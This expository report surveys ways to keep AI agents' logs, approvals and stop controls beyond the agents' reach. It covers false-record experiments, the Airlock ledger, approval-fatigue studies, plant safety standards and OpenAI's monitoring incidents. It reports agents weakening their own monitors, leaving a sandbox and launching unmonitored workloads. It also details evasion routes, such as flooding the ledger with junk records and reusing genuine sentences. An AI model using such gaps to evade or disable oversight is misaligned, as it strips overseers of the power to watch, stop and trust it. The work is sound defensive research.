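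Under the resulting policy, each external email with an attachment needs a *grant*, a signed permission from an authorization server. The grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The agent logs its actions, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and computes each attachment's hash itself.

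One email easily passes the test because the server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the approved file to the approved recipient four seconds later.

The gateway delivered another email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation for it from the agent's own chat window but no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant covering it either. This email alone contradicts the firm's claim. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded a click under somebody's account. The agent's software wrote that record, so it could have created it without a click or changed the recipient afterwards.

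Two more emails cannot be classified. For the first, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so the missing grant may be a gap in the records rather than a violation. For the second, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account.

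The same distinction matters for the backup script. Suppose the agent asks the engineer, "Delete old backups?", and she clicks yes. If her click authorises the deletion tool in general, the agent can call it with any list of files. An approval bound to the action's arguments would name the twelve backups she agreed to delete, and the storage service could refuse to delete any others. Zhao likewise recommends that the mail gateway check each grant before delivery, which would prevent a violation instead of only recording it.

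People who have to approve every action separately could tire and start clicking without reading. Zhao's policy therefore lets one grant cover a batch of documents, and an auditor can still check the grant because it lists them. Neither kind of approval shows that the person understood what she approved.

Zhao constructed the case as a teaching example and did not run an agent. The proof shows that a second record is necessary, but experiments would have to test how well one works in practice.

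### The test with 28 false records

Zhao cites one such experiment. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified aider, an open-source coding agent, so that its harness wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a passage the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The researchers also gave the harness a hash chain over its own record.

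A ledger outside the harness recorded the requests and replies between the harness and the model, as well as which processes started and which files changed. A program compared this ledger with the harness's own record. Anything in the ledger but missing from the record was an omission, and anything in the record with no match in the ledger was a fabrication or an alteration.

The hash chain passed verification on all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the false records. The comparison with the outside ledger flagged all 28 runs and raised no false alarms on 28 honest runs of the same harness.

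Neither result is surprising, because a hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or false, and the researchers knew exactly which falsehoods to look for. Dai and colleagues call this the easiest of their tests. In the harder tests, the comparison program usually had to judge records it had not seen before.

| Test | False records found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
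| Harness falsifies its record while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Unseen records from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with a new model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| False entries by a model that knew the rules | 65 of 100 | Not measured |

The single false alarm in the second row makes the method look better than it is. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the ledger, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions. The researchers extended their list after reading those records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the method flagged 37 of the 115. The third row is better evidence because they set every rule before the runs began.

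In the last row, the comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record, because the program checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacking model had been told about the change. It also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

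A harness could also give the model false information. Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log, so the log's record of model traffic contained the same false result. But the log also held the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. So an outside log needs to cover the tools' activity as well as the model's traffic.

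The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. For this and other reasons, 37 of 412 tool calls in one set of runs were missing from its records, affecting 19 of the 28 runs, and nothing in the records indicated that calls were missing.

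Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made subtle changes to 115 records and asked three language models whether each copy looked altered. One model recognised 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, recognised 37% of the altered copies.

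These results come from only five harnesses and 14 tasks of at most seven minutes each, under one operator. The researchers also assumed that the harness could not write to the ledger or reach the model by another route, and they enforced this with separate credentials and a restricted network in the runs with the new model. An agent that escaped its sandbox might defeat those measures. They also assumed that the operator was honest, and partly checked this by comparing the ledger with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which matched exactly.

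### Airlock's ledger

Airlock's supervisor writes its log from a separate confidential virtual machine, so the log does not depend on the sandbox containing the agent. The log, which Abdollahi and colleagues call the agent ledger, records each policy the supervisor loads, each decision it makes on a file request, the connections the agent opens, and the connections and address look-ups that leave the supervisor's machine.

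The ledger records each file creation, renaming and deletion separately. Reads and writes are far more frequent, so it summarises them in one record per open file. If the backups are on the disk that the supervisor controls, the engineer could list every deletion. But if a script overwrote a backup with meaningless data, the ledger would contain only a summary of its writes.

The ledger protects its records as follows:

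1. It numbers each record and adds it to a hash chain.
2. Every two seconds by default, it computes a Merkle root over the latest group of records.
3. It sends the root, the head of the chain and as many of the records as fit in 8 KiB to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service that Microsoft runs.
4. The service returns a signed receipt, which the ledger stores. The records are now *anchored*: any later change to them will fail to match the outside copy.

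The ledger writes a heartbeat record every ten seconds, even when the agent is idle, so a gap means that logging or anchoring has stopped. The first record in the chain is an attestation report that names the ledger's signing key. An auditor can use it to check which software wrote the log, provided nobody has forged the report.

The agent cannot open a new HTTPS connection, the encrypted kind that most web services use, until the outside service has anchored the connection's record. Abdollahi and colleagues added this wait because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine. If the service becomes unreachable, the agent cannot open new HTTPS connections. File requests do not wait for anchoring, so a script could keep deleting local backups.

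The wait added an average of 259 milliseconds per connection, mostly the service's response time. The average task opened 14.6 such connections, for a total wait of 3.8 seconds. Recording file requests added only 0.07 seconds. Mean task time rose 4%, from 91.4 seconds with Airlock alone to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. These times come from the development board that imitates the isolation hardware, but the wait for a remote service should depend less on the board than the other measurements do.

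If an attacker takes over the supervisor, the anchored history survives. The attacker can alter or delete unanchored records from the last few seconds, which may include file operations, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups. If the script deletes 20 files a second, the records of about 40 deletions could be lost with one two-second group. Records of new HTTPS connections are safe from this because of the wait. Nothing the ledger writes after the takeover is reliable.

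The 8 KiB limit leaves another, smaller gap. When a group of records exceeds it, the outside entry holds the records that fit, a count of the rest, and the root. An attacker who later deletes the local copies can destroy the contents of the other records but cannot hide that they existed. If a record takes 200 bytes, one entry holds about 40, so an agent could perhaps exploit the limit by creating hundreds of junk files just before an important deletion.

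### What outside logs still miss

An outside log records what crosses a boundary, so it misses work that stays inside. The agent could search for passwords in files it has already read, or write and test a second script, without making a request that Airlock's supervisor would see. Abdollahi and colleagues state that their design does not provide a complete trace of the agent's computation. A log of requests to the model and its replies captures some of this work, but only if the model runs outside the agent's machine. It does not cover what a script does without calling the model.

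Some actions cross a boundary but leave too little detail in the log. Airlock's ledger records that the agent connected to the cloud storage service, but not the requests inside that connection. One connection could carry a thousand deletions, and only the service's own log would list them. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the last tool result of a run never went back to the model, so the ledger held the program's exit code but not its output.

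Other actions go through channels that have no recorder. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in multi-agent systems, places recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers the events it records, so a missing number reveals a deleted record. These recorders would miss the clean-up script's direct calls to the operating system, although the design treats the five points as ones an agent cannot avoid if it is to act. *HANSARD* states that its guarantee does not extend to channels without a recorder.

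Airlock leaves far fewer such paths on the agent's machine, but a permitted service can still act for the agent elsewhere. Suppose the network policy lets the agent submit jobs to the company's build server, and one of those jobs deletes the backups. Airlock's ledger would show an ordinary connection to the build server. The storage service would list the deletions under the build server's account, so the engineer would need the build server's records to trace the deletions to the agent.

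## Experiments on whether people notice a false display or a bad request

Every protected channel ends with a person reading a screen. Encryption and isolation can assure the engineer that a message came from the supervisor unchanged, but they can't ensure that it is true or that she reads it. Shostack + Friends' *TrustZone and Security Usability* (2013) relays a similar point about phones. A malicious program can imitate a trusted screen and get the owner to type in secrets, however well the processor isolates them.

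Suppose the agent is about to delete last night's backup. Software under its control could draw a false display that looks like the supervisor's window and reports that the clean-up has finished. Or the real supervisor could accurately show a request that the agent had worded as "remove expired backups". The request could also plainly name last night's backup, and the engineer could approve it without reading it. A trusted path protects her only from the false display, and only if she uses it.

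### Bank customers who logged in anyway

Much of the research on false displays concerns the web, where criminals imitate banks. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to look up account details online. Some used their own accounts, while others played the role of a doctor with a test account. Over successive logins, software on the laptop first removed two signs that the site was genuine, the "https" and the lock icon. It then replaced the picture each customer had chosen for recognising the real site with a maintenance notice. Finally, a full-page browser warning advised them not to continue.

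| What the customer saw | Entered the password anyway | Of those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No "https" or lock icon | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in without the picture. Even so, almost everyone continued when a sign was missing, while about half stopped at a warning page that blocked the way. The signs are hard to compare precisely because they were tested in a fixed order, so anyone who reached the warning had already seen two other clues. But the result is evidence against relying on an engineer to notice that a green "verified" badge has disappeared from her dashboard. If the badge matters, the console should block both the log and approvals when it is missing.

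A sign of safety can also do harm by leading people to dismiss warnings. One participant said he ignored the browser warning because he then saw the right picture. An attestation badge could similarly lead an engineer to dismiss other reasons for suspicion.

Most participants were students, and none of the students studied computing or engineering. Three people refused to take part because of privacy concerns, so the sample may have missed some of the most careful customers. Playing a role made people less careful. After the warning, 63% of the role players entered the password, compared with 36% of those risking their own accounts. Later experiments in which participants had nothing to lose may therefore make people look more careless than they are.

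Many legitimate websites displayed these signs incorrectly or not at all, which may have taught people to ignore them. *The Web's Identity Crisis*, by Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, describes a later field experiment on a related sign, which names a website's verified owner. The experiment was far larger than any earlier study of that sign. Google moved the sign out of Chrome's address bar in 2019.

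### A secure attention sequence in daily use

A secure attention key requires more of people than a badge does, because they have to act before anything has gone wrong. Libonati, McCune and Reiter (2011), in *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism*, tested whether 85 students would keep using such a key for about four months. Their system, Bumpy, is designed for a computer controlled by malware. The user types "@@" before a password, and a small protected module intercepts what follows. A separate *trusted monitor* then beeps and shows which website will receive the password.

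The researchers simulated Bumpy on a course website and compared four versions with an ordinary login. After six weeks without attacks, they attacked about half of all logins. In some attacks the monitor showed a rival university as the destination, in others it never updated, and in a third kind the password box already contained "@@". In the last phase, students who had exposed their passwords received an explanation of their mistake.

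| Version | Average login time | Password exposed without an active attack | Password exposed in active attacks | The same, after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "@@" and a monitor | 9.2 s | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| Double-click and a monitor | 8.6 s | 3% | 41% | 18% |
| A different sequence for each site, no monitor | 6.3 s | 12% | 43% | 29% |
| "@@", a monitor and two digits to copy from it | 11.5 s | 6% | 25% | 4% |

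The percentages are the average share of the password that a student exposed to the simulated malware. An ordinary login took 4.4 seconds and would have exposed the whole password. The low figures in the third column mean that students readily learned to use the key, which is encouraging for a console that requires one.

The students did worse when something unusual happened. In the plain "@@" version, they exposed a quarter of the password on average when the monitor showed the rival university. The monitor was correct, and malware could not have altered it, but that helped only the students who looked at it and took its message seriously. Libonati and colleagues suspected that many users couldn't tell an attack from an ordinary software fault or update.

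One version made people copy two digits, which forced them to look at the monitor. This version had the lowest exposure to active attacks after the warnings, but its advantage over the plain version was not statistically significant. Each group had only 16 to 19 students, and some comparisons used far fewer. The monitor was also a minimised window on the same screen, so the study can't show whether people pay more attention to a separate device.

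An approval console could borrow the idea by using a separate display to show how many backups are due for deletion and requiring the engineer to type that number. She would then have to read at least one important fact, although she might learn to copy the number without thinking.

### Genuine messages with misleading content

Neither the key nor the separate display helps if the real supervisor passes on a misleading description. People who work with agents often meet such descriptions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 41% of 203 surveyed developers often found that an agent had claimed to finish a task when parts were missing or broken. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 62.6% of 115 software practitioners said they doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

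People can doubt what they read without knowing which claims are false, and panels of readers missed most of the altered records in tests by Dai and colleagues. The supervisor should therefore mark any text the agent wrote and show the supervisor's own description of the action beside it.

Showing the exact command instead of a summary prevents the agent from choosing the wording, but the engineer may still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on files. For example, a request to run a Python set-up file looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The clean-up script has the same problem, because its name doesn't show which backups it will delete.

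A better prompt would list those backups. The supervisor cannot always predict what a script will do, so the company may have to ask for approval only when the storage service receives the deletion requests. Evidence that this helps is indirect. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, but those developers may simply be more careful people.

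### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The share of bad requests that people catch is a better measure.

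Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice a bad request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with *approval fatigue*, which is the term Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had passed 50 prompts may have included the fastest clickers. The testers also worked in a test environment where their own files were not at risk. Given how much less careful the bank study's role players were, 13.6%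 probably underestimates how often an engineer protecting her company's backups would catch a dangerous command. But the true rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to every action would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

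*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, though better agents could explain part of it. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period.

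Developers' own accounts fit this pattern. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time, although 76.6% still checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions, so many would have trouble finding a bad approval afterwards.

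Some users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

Reducing the number of prompts did not improve oversight in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately. Another first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked excessive actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower.

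The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so Yan's experiment doesn't isolate the reason. For the backup example, the experiment suggests setting "never" for anything the company must not lose. The storage service can then refuse to delete the newest backup whatever the engineer clicks.

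Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Plans may be easier to judge because each appears once and describes the whole task. But users can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% figure isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous one.

### Delays and second approvers

A console could disable its "approve" button for ten seconds to give the engineer time to read, but none of these studies tested a forced delay. As reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* gained experience, they took 3.5 times as long to respond and commented less, so extra time does not necessarily mean extra attention. However, much of that time was probably spent waiting in a queue, which is different from looking at a locked button. A delay could still be worthwhile if it gives an automated check or a colleague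 time to object.

The studies did not test approval by two people either, but Anthropic's result allows a rough calculation. If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 0.254, or about 25%.

It would take sixteen such reviewers to exceed the automated check's 89%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because two reviewers may see the same misleading description, as Guillotine's voters might, and each may rely on the other to read it. A second reviewer helps more if she checks different evidence, such as the storage service's own list of backups on another computer.

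Any extra step should apply to approvals and "resume" commands but not to "stop" commands. A delay or second signature on a stop command would let the script keep deleting while the engineer waited.

### From web users to trained operators

An operator's job is to supervise, whereas bank customers want to check their balance and security is incidental. An operator also has fewer screens to recognise and can learn exactly how a genuine console behaves. Training helped in the Bumpy study, where average exposure to active attacks fell in all four versions after the warnings, although some students did worse.

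Expertise alone does not seem to ensure careful review. Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other respondents for six of seven action types. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The survey cannot show why. These developers may use agents more intensively, though the difference between those who knew of problems and those who did not remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some may also work in a sandbox, where a careless approval does little damage.

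None of these experiments showed a trained operator a false supervisor console, so the bank and Bumpy results are better evidence of how displays fail than of how often an operator would be fooled. A company can test its own staff on bad requests as Anthropic did, by occasionally changing the text of a prompt while ensuring that approval runs nothing harmful. If an engineer rejected all 20 planted requests, the company could be 95% confident that she catches more than 86% of similar requests. If she approved most of them, the company could not count her approval as a safeguard.

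## Operating records from industrial plants and AI developers

Unlike most experiments, operating records sometimes show how an organisation treats a safeguard after years of use, when someone is in a hurry and the safeguard is in the way. The longest records come from chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where engineers have long kept the equipment that runs a process separate from the equipment that stops it.

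### How plants separate protection from control

A chemical plant's *control system* adjusts valves and heaters all day to keep the process running well. Its *safety instrumented system* does almost nothing until a pressure or temperature passes a limit, then closes valves or cuts power to put the plant in a safe state. The control system resembles an agent's harness, which people change constantly, and the safety system resembles the switch that halts the agent.

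IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, requires them to be separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise the protection. A company can avoid this separation only by building the control system to the same safety requirements, which is expensive because every routine change then needs a safety review. Designers also have to consider whether one device, such as a shared pressure sensor, could both cause an emergency and disable the response to it. The beta-factor calculation for two stop paths accounted for the same kind of shared failure.

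The standard also lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection built into an ordinary control system, however reliable the company believes that system to be. A safety system can qualify for a claim of a thousandfold or more. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could claim little risk reduction from a monitor inside the agent's own harness, even if the monitor performed well in tests.

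IEEE 603 covers reactor safety systems, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made the 1991 edition part of the agency's rules. The standard requires the safety system to be independent of all other systems in the plant, and its redundant parts to be independent of each other. Any signal from the safety system to ordinary equipment must pass through an isolation device, which counts as part of the safety system. A gateway between an agent and its supervisor should likewise count as part of the supervisor, because a fault in the gateway can defeat the supervisor.

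Under IEEE 603, operators must also be able to start protective actions by hand from the control room, through a path that depends on as little equipment as possible. People may bypass part of the protection for good reasons, such as repairs, but the control room must display the bypass for as long as it lasts, which makes it hard to forget.

Both standards deal mainly with faults, accidents and human error, rather than with intruders who look for a way around the safety system.

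### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, a security company that investigated the intrusion, described the malware that December and named it Triton.

The safety controllers were separate from the devices that ran the process, but engineers programmed them from a workstation that the intruders could reach through the plant's other networks. Anyone who controlled that workstation could try to reprogram the controllers. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

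The plant shut down anyway. Each controller had three processors that ran the same program and checked one another. FireEye reported that one of these checks failed during the intrusion, and the controllers entered their safe state and stopped the process. FireEye thought the intruders probably had not meant to cause the shutdown.

The fail-safe default therefore worked, but only because the intruders made a mistake. If their changes had passed the check, the plant might have kept running without reliable protection. Responders later said that the plant had also shut down two months earlier, and that staff had attributed that shutdown to an equipment fault. A company whose AI agents have dozens of false stops a day would be even less likely to recognise a genuine one.

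Running on separate hardware did little to protect the plant from the intruders because the means of changing that hardware had not been isolated too. AI developers face the same risk with their monitors.

### Who may change an AI monitor's settings

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

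Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) points out that neither agent was attacking anything. The cases are therefore more like the plant's key switch than an attack on an enclave.

OpenAI said that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. To find out, OpenAI plans to compare pairs of similar tests, rerun agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. The answer will matter a great deal for training but less for the architecture, because an agent that cannot reach the monitor's settings cannot change them, whichever explanation is right.

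As one of its remedies, OpenAI has given Auto-Review specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review is a model-based reviewer that checks what agents try to do, and the company requires it for all internal use of its coding agent Codex. But OpenAI had already expected it to block attempts to get around security measures, and neither of the two runs ended automatically. The new instructions will probably help, but they depend on a model recognising a bad request. A company can get stronger protection by storing the settings where agents' accounts can read but not write them, and having a named person approve each change.

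OpenAI may already keep its monitoring of Codex outside the agent's reach. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that the monitoring runs in the service that handles requests to the model. It also reports that evaluations are easier to run without monitoring because OpenAI does not require it for weaker models. If the report is right, that exemption created the weakness. A safeguard that is optional for some work needs an "off" setting, and the company then has to control who can use that setting.

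Developers could also borrow the bypass display from reactor control rooms. A dashboard could list every workload running without a monitor, who allowed it, and when the exemption ends. The dashboard would have to get its information from the systems that run the workloads, since an agent's own report may be wrong.

### Workloads outside the monitor's coverage

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that monitors it already had did not run on the July 2026 evaluation that led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

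OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra models, the rule applies whenever they use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

Some of the evidence that this monitoring would have helped comes from a replay in which OpenAI ran its newer monitors on the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the breach. But during its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to make a monitor better at recognising the types of behavior in this incident.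 If the replay included those improvements, the monitor had already been adjusted to catch the behavior it was tested on.

A live case from September is better evidence. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI was already monitoring that run.

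OpenAI's October report also disclosed several cases in which an agent had started a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The company still monitored the agent, but not the workload it had started. In the backup example, the equivalent would be recording all of the coding agent's requests but none of the clean-up script's actions.

Gaps like this grow with the number of launches. Suppose agents start 1,000 workloads a day, and each launch has to turn monitoring on. If 1% of launches omit it, ten unmonitored workloads start every day, and some of them may start others. A company can reduce the problem by making each workload inherit the monitoring of whatever launched it. It can also refuse to run any workload without a monitor, which protects against deliberate removal as well as omission.

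OpenAI plans to go in this second direction by requiring a monitoring *safety case* for every category of workload and automatically terminating any that fall short. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, and a regulator has to accept each one. OpenAI approves its own safety cases, though an internal advisory group may review its decisions about safeguards and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

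Automatic termination applies the logic of the heartbeat to monitoring. Its value will depend on how the company defines the categories its safety cases cover. A broad safety case for "data processing" could cover both a harmless spreadsheet job and a script that deletes backups. A useful case for the script would specify which records reach the monitor, who can change that, and what happens to the script if the records stop arriving.

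### Containment and a stop command outside the workload

OpenAI has also rebuilt its training environment. It paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI describes sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that isolate each workload from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. In August it had set the goal that one compromised workload or service should not be enough to open a route to the internet. Reactor designers use the same principle, and Airlock aims for a similar separation for a single agent.

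The company continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but as Anderson observed in 1972, a failed attack does not show that a system is secure. The next models to run there may also be better at breaking out than the ones that tested it.

For stopping research jobs, OpenAI announced a service called Control Room in November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

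1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for an identifier.
2. The job sends the identifier with every request to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier.
5. The engine refuses the job's later requests, so the job gets no more output from the model.

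OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers frequently change the code of individual jobs. An agent that edits its job's code therefore leaves the stop mechanism unchanged. The design still relies on the identifiers, since a job that could use another job's identifier would keep running despite an order to stop it. If an agent's job starts others under new identifiers, Control Room also needs to track which jobs belong together.

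If Control Room fails, the engines deny every request. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to frontier research and was due to cover other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which Control Room could not stop.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds because of a *cache*, a store of recent answers that saves the engine from checking with Control Room on every request. An engine may therefore keep acting on an old approval until it expires.

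Detection and human response can take far longer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that a reviewer model checks frontier training and internal Codex use at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a problem began just after one check, and the responders used all their time, the total delay would be

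30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds, or just over an hour.

A script deleting 20 files a second would delete about 72,700 files in that time. OpenAI wants to reduce the last 35 seconds to zero, which would save only 700 of them. Removing the wait for a person would save many more. According to The Insider, the monitor on frontier training can already order a stop, and in August OpenAI said its eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

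Control Room would not stop the script in any case. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a job's underlying process may keep running after the job loses access to the model. CIOL adds that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results and no figures on how often Control Room has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were mistaken.

### What a customer's monitoring covers

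Companies that use OpenAI's models through its APIs get a separate service, and their coverage depends on technical choices that may seem unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains how these choices affect coverage for the models included in the service.

| How the company's program calls the model | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
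|---|---|---|
| Responses interface, with one of three methods of preserving the conversation's context | Yes | Yes |
| Responses interface, without any of them | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
| Chat Completions interface | No, although other safety checks apply | No |

The choice of interface is therefore also a monitoring setting. If the engineer's company lets the coding agent maintain the program that calls the model, the company should require a person to approve any change to which interface the program uses.

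OpenAI reviews the activity asynchronously, so an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem. An alert that a request is paused means that OpenAI has registered a block. It does not confirm that execution stopped, which an engineer would want to know. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history. The company using the model still needs its own log and its own way to stop the agent's programs.

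### What official guidance and the law require

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable AI agents. The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* defines a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, including those that ensure human oversight. An agent that weakened its monitor without instructions to do so would seem to qualify if the effect was significant. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes actions resulting from prompt injection, because they count as instructed.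 This distinction helps investigators sort causes, but a stop button has to work whether or not the agent's actions were instructed.

Several of the practices concern the two channels directly. Operators should:

- give agents only the access that their tasks need, and route necessary network access through a monitored gateway;
- have people and AI systems attack the monitors to test them;
- have a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, as well as for unintended activity by agents;
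- confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

National Law Review adds that operators should build the controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

The gateway practice implies separation, because a gateway would not restrict an agent that could reconfigure it. The shutdown policy is a fail-safe default in principle, but an operator could follow it by asking staff to watch for outages, which would be much slower than a timer.

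TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive, criticises the practices for covering monitoring of the model, harness, host and network but leaving out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act on other services. The executive's company has an interest in the subject, but the criticism is reasonable because the agent does not write the receiving service's records. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its guidance on managing logs.

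Unlike the practices, Articles 12 and 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding. They will apply to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from December 2027, and to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices, from August 2028. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall into neither group.

Article 12, as quoted by Zhao, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system, understand its limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article requires the log or the stop control to be outside the system's reach. A log that the system could rewrite might satisfy the wording of Article 12, although technical standards or regulators could later require more. The Act's separate cybersecurity duties in Article 15 refer to attempts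 by unauthorised third parties, which does not obviously cover a system altering its own log.

| Rule | What it requires to be separate | What it only requires to exist | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Protection and ordinary control, unless both meet the same safety requirements | Procedures for bypassing protection | Industry standard |
| IEEE 603 | The safety system and all other systems, and the safety system's redundant parts | A display of bypassed protection | Part of US nuclear rules |
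| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Agents and outside networks, with a monitored gateway between them | Monitors, logs and a shutdown policy | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Nothing | Automatic logs | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
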